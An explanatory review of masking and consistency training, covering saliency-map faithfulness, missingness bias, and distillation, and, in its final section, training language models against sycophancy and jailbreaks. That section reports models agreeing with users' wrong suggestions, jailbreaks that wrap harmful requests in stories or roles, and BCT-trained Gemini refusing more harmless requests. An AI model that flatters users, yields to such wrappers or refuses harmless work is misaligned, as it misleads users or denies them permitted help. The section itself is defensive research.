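Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also use the original and fine-tuned networks together to decide when to withhold a prediction. If one network recognises cows by the grass and the other by the animal itself, they will tend to disagree about a horse in a pasture. For a simple linear model, the researchers prove that the two versions agree on a new input exactly when the masked feature has the same relation to the other features as in training.

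### Removing parts at random

Random removal avoids relying on the model's judgement altogether. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Data Augmentation Approach for Natural Language Understanding*, call their version *Cutoff*. It sets part of a sentence's numerical representation to zero: random words, random dimensions of every word's vector, or a continuous span of words. For N cut versions x₁, …, x_N of a sentence x₀, the loss is

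CE(x₀, y) + a · Σ CE(x_i, y) + λ · JS(p(x₀), p(x₁), …, p(x_N)),

where CE is the cross-entropy with the correct label, a is the weight of the augmentation loss, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence over all N + 1 predictions.

Shen and colleagues tested Cutoff on RoBERTa, a language model, using eight language-understanding tasks. Removing spans worked best. It averaged 87.3 with the smaller RoBERTa, compared with 86.8 for an adversarial method. With the larger one it averaged 90.3, compared with 90.0 for the best adversarial method and 90.1 for augmentation by translating sentences into another language and back. The differences are small, but Cutoff needs less computation than adversarial training because it does not have to search for a perturbation.

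Removing random parts of a long review usually preserves its label, but deleting "not" from "not good" reverses the meaning. These averages also don't separate the effect of the consistency penalty from the effect of training on the cut sentences and their labels.

In *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Yusuf, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested the two effects separately on images. They fine-tuned CLIP to distinguish live faces from printed photographs and replayed videos, and blanked a random 30% of the patches in each image. The penalty was the KL divergence from a fixed prediction for the unblanked image, with a weight of 0.1. A third component trained the network to predict a teacher's internal features at the blanked positions. The table gives the average error on four datasets not used for training.

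| Training | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Labels on whole images only | 3.97 |
| With consistency penalty | 5.33 |
| With labels on masked images | 4.85 |
| With feature prediction | 4.98 |
| All three, without consistency penalty | 4.97 |
| All three | 3.74 |

The row "All three, without consistency penalty" contains only the other two components. The penalty raised the error alone but lowered it when added to the other two, and Yusuf and colleagues do not explain why. The full method improved on plain training by only 0.23 points, and they used labelled validation images from the test datasets to choose which saved model to evaluate. The result is therefore weak evidence for random masking, and suggests that adding a consistency penalty to an already strong model can harm it.

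### Learned masks

A model can also learn what to remove. Luo, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Research Replication Prediction via Variational Contextual Consistency Sentence Masking*, trained a network to predict whether the findings of a social-science paper would replicate. A second network chooses which sentences to keep, taking the surrounding sentences into account. If z is the masked paper, the loss for a labelled paper is

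−ln q(y | z) + β · KL(p(z | x) ‖ r(z)),

averaged over the masks that the second network might choose. The first term rewards a correct prediction from the remaining sentences. The second limits how much information about the full paper x the mask lets through, by keeping the distribution of masked papers close to a fixed reference r. For unlabelled papers, the model's own prediction from the full text replaces the label y, which turns the first term into a consistency penalty.

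Luo and colleagues had 300 labelled papers for training, 2,170 unlabelled ones and 99 for testing. Consistency training on the unlabelled papers raised the accuracy of their BERT model from 65.66% to 68.69%, a difference of three papers. It had a larger effect on the explanations. Removing the 20 most important sentences lowered the probability of the predicted class, a form of comprehensiveness, by an average of 24.0 points with consistency training and 16.4 without it. The model without consistency training did not use the unlabelled papers, so the comparison shows the combined benefit of the penalty and the extra papers.

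Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, applied a similar idea to images. One network produces a mask, and a classifier receives both the original image and a version with noise in the masked regions. The noise has the same average and spread as the image's pixels. The loss is the sum of five equally weighted terms:

- the classification loss on the original image
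- the classification loss on the masked image
- a penalty that keeps the mask sparse
- a penalty that keeps it smooth
- the mean squared difference between the classifier's internal representations of the two images.

On CIFAR-100, the last term raised accuracy from 72.98% to 73.81% on original images and from 65.26% to 67.19% on masked ones.

Formby and colleagues then pasted objects from ImageNet onto new backgrounds, such as a jay on a beach. An ordinary classifier was right 57.23% of the time. Their classifier was right 59.97% of the time when given the masked image, but only 57.31% when given the whole image. The improvement therefore came from removing part of the background before classification, as training with masks had barely reduced the classifier's reliance on backgrounds.

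### Sufficient subsets

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) trains a model to output a short explanation with each prediction. The explanation is a *sufficient subset*, a set of features that preserves the prediction when the other features change. The paper proves that finding the smallest such subset for a trained network is NP-complete even if the replacement values are fixed, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

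Their network gives every feature a score between 0 and 1 and keeps those that score at least 0.5. It then classifies a second version of the input in which only these features are intact. The loss is

−ln p_y(x) − λ · ln p_c(x_S) + ξ · Σ s_i,

where c is the class that the model predicts for the full input, x_S is the masked version, and s_i is the score of feature i. The middle term is a consistency penalty that treats the model's prediction as a label, like FixMatch without the confidence threshold. The last term keeps the subset small, since otherwise the model could keep the entire input.

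The subset's size depends heavily on what happens to the other features. On handwritten digits, 1.42% of the pixels (about 11) preserved 99.3% of the predictions when an attacker could change each of the others by up to 0.12. That change leaves most of the digit visible. When the program turned all the other pixels black, the subset had to contain 23.69% of the pixels, and it preserved 96.5% of the predictions.

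Subsets of 0.46% of the pixels preserved 80.9% of the model's predictions under attack on ImageNet. Anchors, a method that searches for such subsets after ordinary training, kept 20.3% of the pixels and preserved 88.9% of the predictions. It took about two minutes per image, whereas the model trained to produce the subsets itself took about a tenth of a millisecond. Producing explanations lowered the model's accuracy by 4.7 points on ImageNet and 1.96 on CIFAR-10, but by less than one point on two text tasks.

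The circularity remains because Bassan and colleagues define sufficiency relative to the model's own prediction. If a model recognises cows by the grass, a patch of grass counts as a sufficient subset.

### Using a stronger teacher

One way to avoid this circularity is to let a better model judge what is irrelevant. *Learning to Focus* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called *LeaF*, which trains small language models (students) to imitate large ones (teachers) on mathematics and programming problems. LeaF starts with problems that the teacher solves and the student doesn't. For each token (a word or part of a word), it computes the size of the gradient in both models and rescales it to between 0 and 1. A token that scores 0.9 for the student and 0.1 for the teacher is probably a distraction, but LeaF treats it as one only if both models answer correctly without it.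 This guards against deleting information that the problem needs.

LeaF then trains the student on the original problem x and on a version x̃ without one distracting span:

total loss = λ · KL(teacher(x) ‖ student(x)) + (1 − λ) · KL(teacher(x̃) ‖ student(x̃)).

The loss never compares the student's two predictions directly. They become consistent only if the teacher gives similar answers to both versions.

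The table gives average accuracy in per cent on three mathematics tests and three programming tests. Ordinary distillation uses only the original problems, and this version of LeaF also removes distracting spans from earlier parts of the answer.

| Student | Maths, ordinary distillation | Maths, LeaF | Code, ordinary distillation | Code, LeaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 33.0 | 34.7 | 17.4 | 19.8 |
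| Llama 3.2, 3B | 50.3 | 53.2 | 31.9 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 60.4 | 62.5 | 19.8 | 21.9 |

The gains were consistent, ranging from 1.7 to 2.9 points, but they depended on removing the right tokens. When Guo and colleagues removed the same number of tokens at random, the student did worse than with ordinary distillation on two of the three mathematics tests. Removing all the distracting spans at once worked less well than removing one at a time, probably because it left the text incoherent.

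They also report that deleting distracting tokens from the prompts, without further training, raised the students' accuracy by more than 20% on mathematics problems from the training data. This figure is less informative than it looks because they tested only problems the student had previously got wrong, so accuracy could not fall.

LeaF depends on the teacher relying less on spurious tokens than the student does. If both models rely on the same spurious token, their gradients will be similar and LeaF will leave the token in place.

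## Does ignoring removed inputs make a model more interpretable or more reliable?

Training a model to ignore removed inputs might make its saliency maps look cleaner, make the maps more faithful to what the model uses, or make the model rely on better features. Evidence for one of these effects does not establish the others.

A saliency map can highlight a plausible region without faithfully showing what the network relied on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared seven kinds of saliency map for a network that classifies breast MRI scans. Most of the maps that explain a particular class highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, but the network's confidence fell by very different amounts when the researchers removed the regions that each map ranked highest. A map may highlight a lesion simply because of the structure of the image.

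A faithful map can also reveal poor reasons. If a network recognises cows by the grass, a faithful map highlights the grass. If training moved the highlight to the cow while the network still used the grass, the map would look better but explain the prediction less accurately.

### The problem with removing inputs

To test whether a saliency map is faithful, researchers usually remove the parts of the image it highlights and measure how the prediction changes. But they have to replace the removed pixels with something, such as black, noise or an average colour, and the network's training data rarely includes images like that. If accuracy drops, the prediction may have depended on the missing pixels, or the altered image may just be too different from the training data.

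Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much unfamiliar inputs can reduce a network's accuracy. Their network classified 76.68% of ImageNet pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures altered the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held enough information to classify most of the pictures, but the original network could not use it.

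They therefore proposed a test called *ROAR*, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and compute a saliency map for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.
4. Repeat this for different shares of pixels, and compare the results with random removal.

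If a map identifies the important pixels, removing them should reduce accuracy more than removing random pixels. For plain gradients and integrated gradients, it reduced accuracy less, on all three image datasets and for every share of pixels removed. For two methods that combine the maps of many noisy copies of an image, it reduced accuracy much more than random removal did.

Hooker and colleagues also tried a small problem in which they knew that only 4 of the 16 features were informative. They removed the uninformative features first, which is the worst possible order. Accuracy still fell quickly when they didn't retrain the model, so the worst possible map looked good. When they did retrain it, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left.

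However, retraining tests a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose the original network recognises cows by the grass, and the map correctly highlights the grass. A new network trained on images without the grass can learn to recognise the animal instead. Its accuracy stays high, so the map looks unfaithful even though it was right about the original network.

ROAR can also give maps better scores for reasons unrelated to the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each picture in a set of bird photographs. Accuracy after retraining was 71.0% when they removed scattered random pixels and 28.2% when they removed a single random rectangle. Neither choice depends on the network, but ROAR would rank the rectangle far higher because it hides whole parts of the bird. Blurring a saliency map similarly makes its highlighted areas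 more compact. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and 78 of 81 results on ROAD, a later variant meant to reduce such problems.

### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of ImageNet photographs and found that a convolutional network increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant patches first, and with a quarter of the image missing, the predictions had little to do with the original class.

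This *missingness bias* undermines explanations that depend on removing parts of the input. LIME, a popular method, blanks different regions of a picture and estimates how much each region affects the prediction. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours and found that the explanations for the convolutional network agreed with one another little more than random explanations would. Removing the regions that LIME ranked highest changed the network's predictions about as fast as removing random regions did.

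A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and can process any subset of them, so researchers can remove a patch without filling the gap. The transformer that Jain and colleagues tested kept its original predictions much longer as patches were removed, and its LIME explanations clearly did better than random ones.

The choice of values used to fill removed patches still matters in recent work. Poolpol and colleagues removed patches from breast scans in order of saliency and measured the area under the curve of the network's confidence. A smaller area means that confidence fell faster and the saliency map was better. Their "black" and "white" fill values lay outside the range of the test scans. *Attention masking* prevents the transformer from using a patch at all.

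| How the patches were removed | Random map | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

When inputs were removed with black patches, Grad-CAM was barely distinguishable from a random map and HiResCAM looked slightly worse than one. With attention masking, both were clearly better than random. The study covers one network, which classified only 57% of 116 test scans correctly, so the ranking of the maps may not hold elsewhere. But it shows that a faithfulness score depends on how inputs are removed as well as on the map.

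### Training on masked inputs

If unfamiliar inputs make the test unreliable, one solution is to train the model on them. Jain and colleagues found that missingness bias shrank when they trained the convolutional network with half of the patches missing at random. This is a good reason to train on masked inputs even if doing so doesn't change what the network bases its predictions on.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains why a single trained model's familiarity with altered inputs matters. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a program measures a word's importance by replacing it with a blank token. The blank never appeared in training, so the model's response to it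 depends largely on accidents such as its random starting parameters, and the explanation partly reflects those accidents.

Their remedy adds a reduced copy of each text to the training batch. The copy keeps the original label and a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, while accuracy on reduced texts rose by up to 22.9 points.

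However, faithfulness scores often got worse. For each text, Hase and colleagues drew random sets of words and kept the set with the best score. On a dataset of yes/no questions, the comprehensiveness of these explanations fell from 55.8 points for the ordinary model to 31.6 for the model trained on texts with words removed. They argue that the ordinary model's higher score was partly an artefact, because a search can more easily find words that drive a model's confidence to an extreme when the model has never seen texts with words removed. Lower scores can therefore be more trustworthy.

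Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) developed this idea further in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 text-classification datasets. In each batch, they left half of the texts intact and masked a random share of each remaining text, between 0% and 100%. They trained on the correct labels for both halves, so their method is data augmentation without a consistency penalty.

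Masked fine-tuning did not lower accuracy on complete texts, though it sometimes needed about twice as many passes through the data. Half the texts had to stay intact, because masking every text lowered accuracy and often made training unstable. When Madsen and colleagues masked all the words in the test texts, the ordinary models did worse than always guessing the most common class. The models with masked fine-tuning roughly matched that guess, which is about the best possible result without any words.

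Madsen and colleagues also tested whether the masked texts still resembled the model's training inputs. They used a statistical test to compare the model's internal values on each masked text with its values on validation texts masked at random. With masked fine-tuning, the test found almost no sign of unusual inputs, except on a few datasets when every word was masked. Passing the test doesn't prove that a text resembles the training inputs, but failing it would have been strong evidence that it doesn't.

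To measure faithfulness, they masked the words that a map ranked highest, recomputed the map, and repeated this until every word was masked. The score is the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for random masking. The table lists scores for judging the sentiment of film-review sentences and for an artificial reading task. A signed map distinguishes words that support the prediction from words that count against it.

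| Explanation | Sentiment | Reading task |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Masking one word at a time, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Search for the most damaging order | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Explanations that use masking did best, which makes sense because the model can handle masked text. The method in the last row has an advantage because its search optimises the faithfulness score directly.

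These results show that training on masked inputs makes faithfulness easier to measure, but not that it makes a given map more faithful. Showing that would require a valid score for the same model without masked fine-tuning, which Madsen and colleagues acknowledge their method can't provide. They compared their scores with those from an earlier study that used retraining. On the sentiment task, gradient maps achieved 40.4% of a theoretical maximum, against 26.1% in that study, but the models and procedures differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

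### Gains built into the score

Another problem is that a consistency penalty can optimise the faithfulness score itself. For example, saliency guided training penalises the KL divergence between a model's predictions on a full text and on only its most influential words, which is nearly what sufficiency, a faithfulness score, measures.

The penalty limits how large the sufficiency score can be. By Pinsker's inequality, if the KL divergence between two predictions is K, the probabilities they give to any answer differ by at most √(K/2). If training reduces the penalty on a review to 0.02, the sufficiency score for the words it kept cannot exceed √0.01 = 0.1, regardless of why the model made its prediction. A model that always makes the same prediction gets a perfect sufficiency score of zero for every map. Its comprehensiveness is also zero, the worst result for that measure, so the two scores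 need to appear together.

Hase and colleagues found a similar pattern for integrated gradients. The table compares ordinary models with models trained on randomly reduced texts. Scores are in percentage points, and a negative sufficiency means the model was more confident with only the highlighted words.

| Task | Sufficiency, ordinary (lower is better) | Sufficiency, reduced texts | Comprehensiveness, ordinary (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, reduced texts |
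|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| Yes/no questions | 20.8 | 9.1 | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| Results of medical trials | 1.2 | −3.0 | 26.5 | 20.9 |
| Checking claims | 9.7 | 5.0 | 17.8 | 13.7 |
| Reading comprehension | 13.2 | 4.7 | 15.5 | 11.8 |

Sufficiency improved on all five tasks, while comprehensiveness got worse on four. One likely reason is that a model trained on reduced texts learns to predict from whatever words remain, so keeping a few words is more often enough to preserve the prediction, and removing a few changes it less. Neither result shows that the map has become better at finding the words that matter.

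Comparing each map with a random map *for the same model* removes much of this built-in gain. If training lets a model classify a review from any half of its words, random maps score better too, and the real map's margin over them does not grow. Madsen and colleagues measure this margin. They also mask words at random during training, so training does not favour any particular map.

### Confidence without evidence

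A model that ignores missing inputs may keep making a prediction after the evidence for it is gone. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, found this in models that had not been specially trained to ignore missing inputs. They repeatedly removed the least important word, as judged by gradients, as long as the prediction stayed the same. A reading-comprehension model answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly with 78% confidence. When the question was cut to just "did", the model gave the same answer with 91% confidence.

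Such cases were typical. The questions for the reading-comprehension model shrank to an average of 2.3 words. People scored 80.6 on the original questions and 31.7 on the reduced ones, while the reduction was designed to keep the model's answers the same. For questions about pictures, people's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. A consistency penalty would be low for these models because their predictions barely changed, even though they should have changed. This is a form of the excessive invariance described earlier.

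Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found the same problem in images. They searched each CIFAR-10 picture for the 5% of pixels that best preserved the network's prediction, and masked the rest. One network classified 95.2% of the full pictures correctly and 94.8% of the reduced ones, and was slightly more confident on the reduced ones. People classified only 19.2% of such pictures correctly. On ImageNet, a network needed an average of 9% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence. These pixels were often at the edges of the picture. In a picture of a pizza, many were on the plate and the table.

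These masked pictures are strange inputs too, so the network's confidence might be an accident. To check, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the masked pictures alone, which reached 95.0% accuracy on masked test pictures. They conclude that the scattered pixels contain real statistical patterns that generalise within the dataset.

Another possible explanation is that the arrangement of the kept pixels reveals the original network's prediction, since that prediction determined which pixels to keep. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) report in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* that all the saliency methods they had analysed on simple logical tasks encoded some information about the class in their scores. A new network might therefore learn to use the pattern of the mask as well as the colours of the pixels. The result shows that the reduced pictures contain enough information to classify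 them, but some of that information may have come from the selection of pixels.

By contrast, when Carter and colleagues blanked a random 20% of the pixels in training and test pictures, the same type of network needed more pixels to reach a given confidence. Its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.2% on ordinary pictures but rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on corrupted ones. Training with missing inputs can thus make a model more reliable without teaching it to be confident on almost no evidence.

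### When a model should become less certain

Feng and colleagues corrected their models with almost the opposite of a consistency penalty. They fine-tuned the models to *maximise*

Σ ln p_y(x) + λ · Σ H(p(x̃)),

where x is an ordinary example with correct answer y, x̃ is an example reduced to a few meaningless words, and H is the entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. The first term keeps the model accurate on complete inputs. The second makes it uncertain on the remnants.

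Accuracy on complete inputs barely changed, rising from 77.4 to 78.0 for reading comprehension. The average length of a fully reduced question in that task rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and people understood the new remnants better, scoring 51.6 instead of 31.7. The question about Tesla now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", on which the model's confidence was 52%. The gains on the other tasks were smaller. Feng and colleagues also tried training for uncertainty on questions with words removed at random. This did not help, so it was important to train on examples that had made the model wrongly confident.

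A model should keep its prediction only if the remaining input still supports it. For example, it should still answer "cow" if a program blanks the grass behind a cow, but become uncertain if the program blanks the cow itself.

Many cases lie in between. Suppose that masking one word turns both "very good" and "not good" into "___ good", and that three quarters of the reviews that produce this phrase are positive. The correct prediction for the masked phrase is then 75% positive. A consistency penalty can teach the model this prediction if the clean predictions are fixed and correct. The average of KL(p(x) ‖ q) over the originals x that produce the masked text is smallest when q is the average of their clean predictions, which is 75% positive here. A penalty of 0.56 remains because no single prediction can match both originals. Training on masked texts with their correct labels also leads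 to 75%.

Three things can spoil this result:

- If training adjusts both predictions and λ is large, the penalty pulls the predictions for "very good" and "not good" towards each other. The model then loses information that it needs on complete texts.
- If each masked text in the training data has only one possible original, as is usual for long texts, the target is a single confident prediction. The model may memorise it instead of learning how uncertain to be.
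- If the mask depends on the prediction, it can give the answer away. Suppose a program tends to keep the word "film" only when the model predicts a negative review. The model can then learn that "film" on its own means "negative".

The last problem is a reason to prefer random masks to masks based on the model's gradients, at least when the model's confidence matters. Maximising entropy also pushes the prediction for a fully masked review towards 50%, but if 75% of all reviews are positive, the right prediction is 75%. Entropy training suits inputs that people cannot interpret, while masked texts that still contain some evidence need labels or an averaged target.

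A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when it is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. The usual way to calibrate a trained model is to rescale all its confidences with a single number, chosen on ordinary held-out examples. Feng and colleagues point out that this does not correct overconfidence on particular inputs, such as reduced questions.

A better check is to remove random shares of the input and compare average confidence with accuracy at each level. The right confidence at a given level depends on how the model was trained. With a random 5% of the pixels left, the ordinary network that Carter and colleagues tested was right 10.1% of the time, which is chance level. The same type of network trained on such pictures was right 51.3% of the time. An average confidence of 50% would therefore be far too high for the first network and about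 right for the second. The studies of removal described here mostly report accuracy or confidence and seldom compare the two, so they give little direct evidence that masked training improves calibration.

### Does correcting the map improve generalisation?

If better maps reflected better reasons, training that improves a network's maps should also help it under new conditions. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested this on chest X-rays. They marked the relevant part of each training image and scrambled the pixels outside it. Their method, *ActDiff*, is a consistency penalty on the network's internal representations:

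total loss = task loss + λ · ‖h(masked x) − h(x)‖,

where h gives the values in one of the network's layers. Unlike saliency guided training, it does not use the network's own judgement of what is irrelevant.

One task was to detect an enlarged heart. During training, 90% of the sick patients came from one source of images, and in testing most came from another. In the other task, detecting pneumonia, the angle of the X-ray was misleading in the same way. The table gives the AUROC on the test images and the overlap between the network's integrated-gradient maps and the marked regions (the area they share divided by the total area they cover together). GradMask directly penalises gradients outside the marked region.

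| Training | Heart, AUROC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUROC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

The maps were a poor guide to which network generalised best. On the heart task, ActDiff produced the best maps, but training on masked images alone gave a higher AUROC. On pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUROC from 0.20, far below chance, to 0.68, but its maps overlapped less with the marked regions than the ordinary network's did.

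When the source or angle did not predict the disease, ActDiff lowered the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.63 on the heart task, with large differences between runs, and from 0.76 to 0.60 on pneumonia. GradMask changed both results by only 0.01.

Viviano and colleagues suggest two reasons why better maps did not reliably go with better generalisation. Filters learned inside the marked region may also respond to things outside it, and misleading features can lie inside the region. On artificial pictures, where the misleading feature was a small box away from the relevant shapes, better maps did go with better generalisation. Maps may therefore be a useful guide when a misleading feature has a clear location, but not when it affects the whole image, as scanner settings might. The X-ray experiments were small and the changes in conditions were extreme, so the relationship could be stronger elsewhere.

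Work on text also suggests that training can change a model's saliency maps without much changing which inputs the model relies on. *Explanation regularisation* trains a model so that its saliency maps match the words people consider important. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) found that this improved average classification performance on unfamiliar kinds of text, but mostly affected the type of map used in training. Other types of map for the same models hardly changed, which would be surprising if the models had started relying on the words people marked. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title.

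Human guidance can still be useful. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) reports that training networks to match regions marked by people improves generalisation in detecting synthetic faces and fake irises, and that guiding the difference between the maps for the two possible answers improves it further. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) found that with more reliable guide maps, accuracy on two unfamiliar photograph collections rose from 39.04% to 45.44% and from 46.59% to 56.80%. These gains are evidence that guidance can improve predictions under new conditions, but a separate test is needed to establish whether the resulting maps are faithful.

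## How is the idea used to train language models?

A language model's answer can change when a prompt contains an irrelevant remark. Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and A is correct. Given the question alone, a model picks A 90% of the time. When the user adds "I think the answer is B", it picks A 40% of the time. The question alone is the *clean prompt*, the question with the remark is the *wrapped prompt*, and the remark is a *cue*. This model shows *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right.

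Consistency training treats the cue as a perturbation and trains the model to respond to a prompt with the cue as it already responds to the same prompt without it. The target is the model's own answer to the prompt without the cue, so nobody has to write or label new answers. The quality of that answer limits the training, and *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) warns that the method can reinforce bad behaviour the model already has.

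### Fine-tuning on the clean answer

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the simplest version, *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT):

1. Give the model the clean prompt and save its answer y, including any reasoning it writes first.
2. Add a cue that points to a randomly chosen option.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce y in response to the wrapped prompt, using the loss −ln p(y | wrapped prompt).

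In the example, the saved answer is "A" nine times out of ten, and the loss on "A" is −ln 0.40 = 0.92. Averaged over many saved answers, the loss equals KL(clean ‖ wrapped) plus a constant, so BCT is a consistency penalty with a fixed clean teacher. To preserve the model's other abilities, Chua and colleagues made half of the training examples ordinary instructions paired with the model's own replies.

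They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo on one kind of cue, in which the user suggests an answer, then tested it on new tasks with this cue and eight others. For most cues, the score is how much more often the model picks a particular wrong answer with the cue than without it, so the model in the example would score 60 − 10 = 50 points. For the "Are you sure?" and option-order cues, the score is how often the answer changes. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on clean prompts and its own answers to them.

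| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt includes an example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

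The effect of the trained cue fell by 86%, and the average effect of the other cues fell by 37%. Judging by the control, extra fine-tuning alone accounts for 5 of the 16 points gained on the other cues. When the training cue had one fixed wording instead of many paraphrases, the average effect of the other cues fell by only 20%.

BCT helped least with arguments and with the order of the options. Chua and colleagues suggest that an argument leads the model to copy flawed steps, not just favour an answer, and that with option order there is no text for the model to ignore. Option order also has no clean prompt, because the options must appear in some order. The training also didn't make the model's answers more consistent across paraphrases of the same question.

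The cost in accuracy was small. On clean prompts, accuracy was 62.9% before training, 61.1% for the control and 61.5% with BCT.

### Matching internal activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tried training a model to match its *activations* on the wrapped prompt to those on the clean one. Activations are the lists of numbers a language model computes for each token at each layer. If they were the same for both prompts, the cue could have little effect on the answer.

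They first tested this idea without any training. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on a wrapped prompt and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompt, a technique called *activation patching*. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without patching. Patching a single layer raised the figure only to 65%, which suggests that the cue affects the answer through many layers.

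*Activation consistency training* (ACT) teaches the model to produce the patched activations itself. Its loss is the average, over layers l and token positions t, of

‖ h(wrapped)ₗₜ − h₀(clean)ₗₜ ‖²,

where h is the model in training and h₀ is a fixed copy of the original. Training on every position made the model's behaviour diverge, so Irpan and colleagues used only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. ACT had a weight of 10⁻⁴ and BCT a weight of 1. As with the image methods, the two weights are not directly comparable, and even small gradients from the activation loss could change the model's behaviour a lot.

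They compared the methods on sycophancy and on *jailbreaks*, prompts that wrap a harmful request in a story, role or other text meant to stop the model from refusing. For jailbreaks, they trained only on requests that the model refused when asked directly but answered when wrapped. The table gives the percentage of wrong suggestions that each model resisted and the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded on one set of harmful requests.

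| Model | Resisted, untrained | Resisted, BCT | Resisted, ACT | Attacks, untrained | Attacks, BCT | Attacks, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 54.4 | 2.1 | 16.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.3 | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 72.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 76.4 | 11.0 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |

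The two methods did about equally well on sycophancy, and neither changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by more than 2.5 points. BCT was much better at stopping jailbreaks, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash refuse more harmless requests. On a test of harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, the share the model answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% with BCT and to 95.2% with ACT. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce this problem, but they included none in these experiments.

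BCT and ACT also change the model in different ways. During BCT on Gemma 3 4B, the activations on clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart even as the answers became more alike. During ACT, the BCT loss barely fell.

### Fresh and stale targets

Developers could also fine-tune a model on good answers from an existing dataset, but Irpan and colleagues point out that such data can become stale. The answers may follow rules the developer has since changed, so training on them would restore an old policy. They may also come from a weaker model, which would make the new model worse. Consistency training avoids both problems by generating the targets from the current model just before training.

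The sycophancy results support this argument. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.3% on MMLU before training and 89.1% after BCT. When Irpan and colleagues trained it on old answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo instead, its MMLU score fell to 66.4%, and it resisted wrong suggestions 81.4% of the time, down from 86.0% before training.

For jailbreaks, the old answers came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the previous generation. Attacks succeeded 11.2% of the time against the model trained on old answers and 2.9% against the one trained on fresh answers, but the model trained on old answers responded to more of the harmless requests (87.5% versus 73.1%). Irpan and colleagues suggest that the older model may not have been outdated enough to do much damage. Fresh targets are probably most useful when the alternative is data from a much weaker model.

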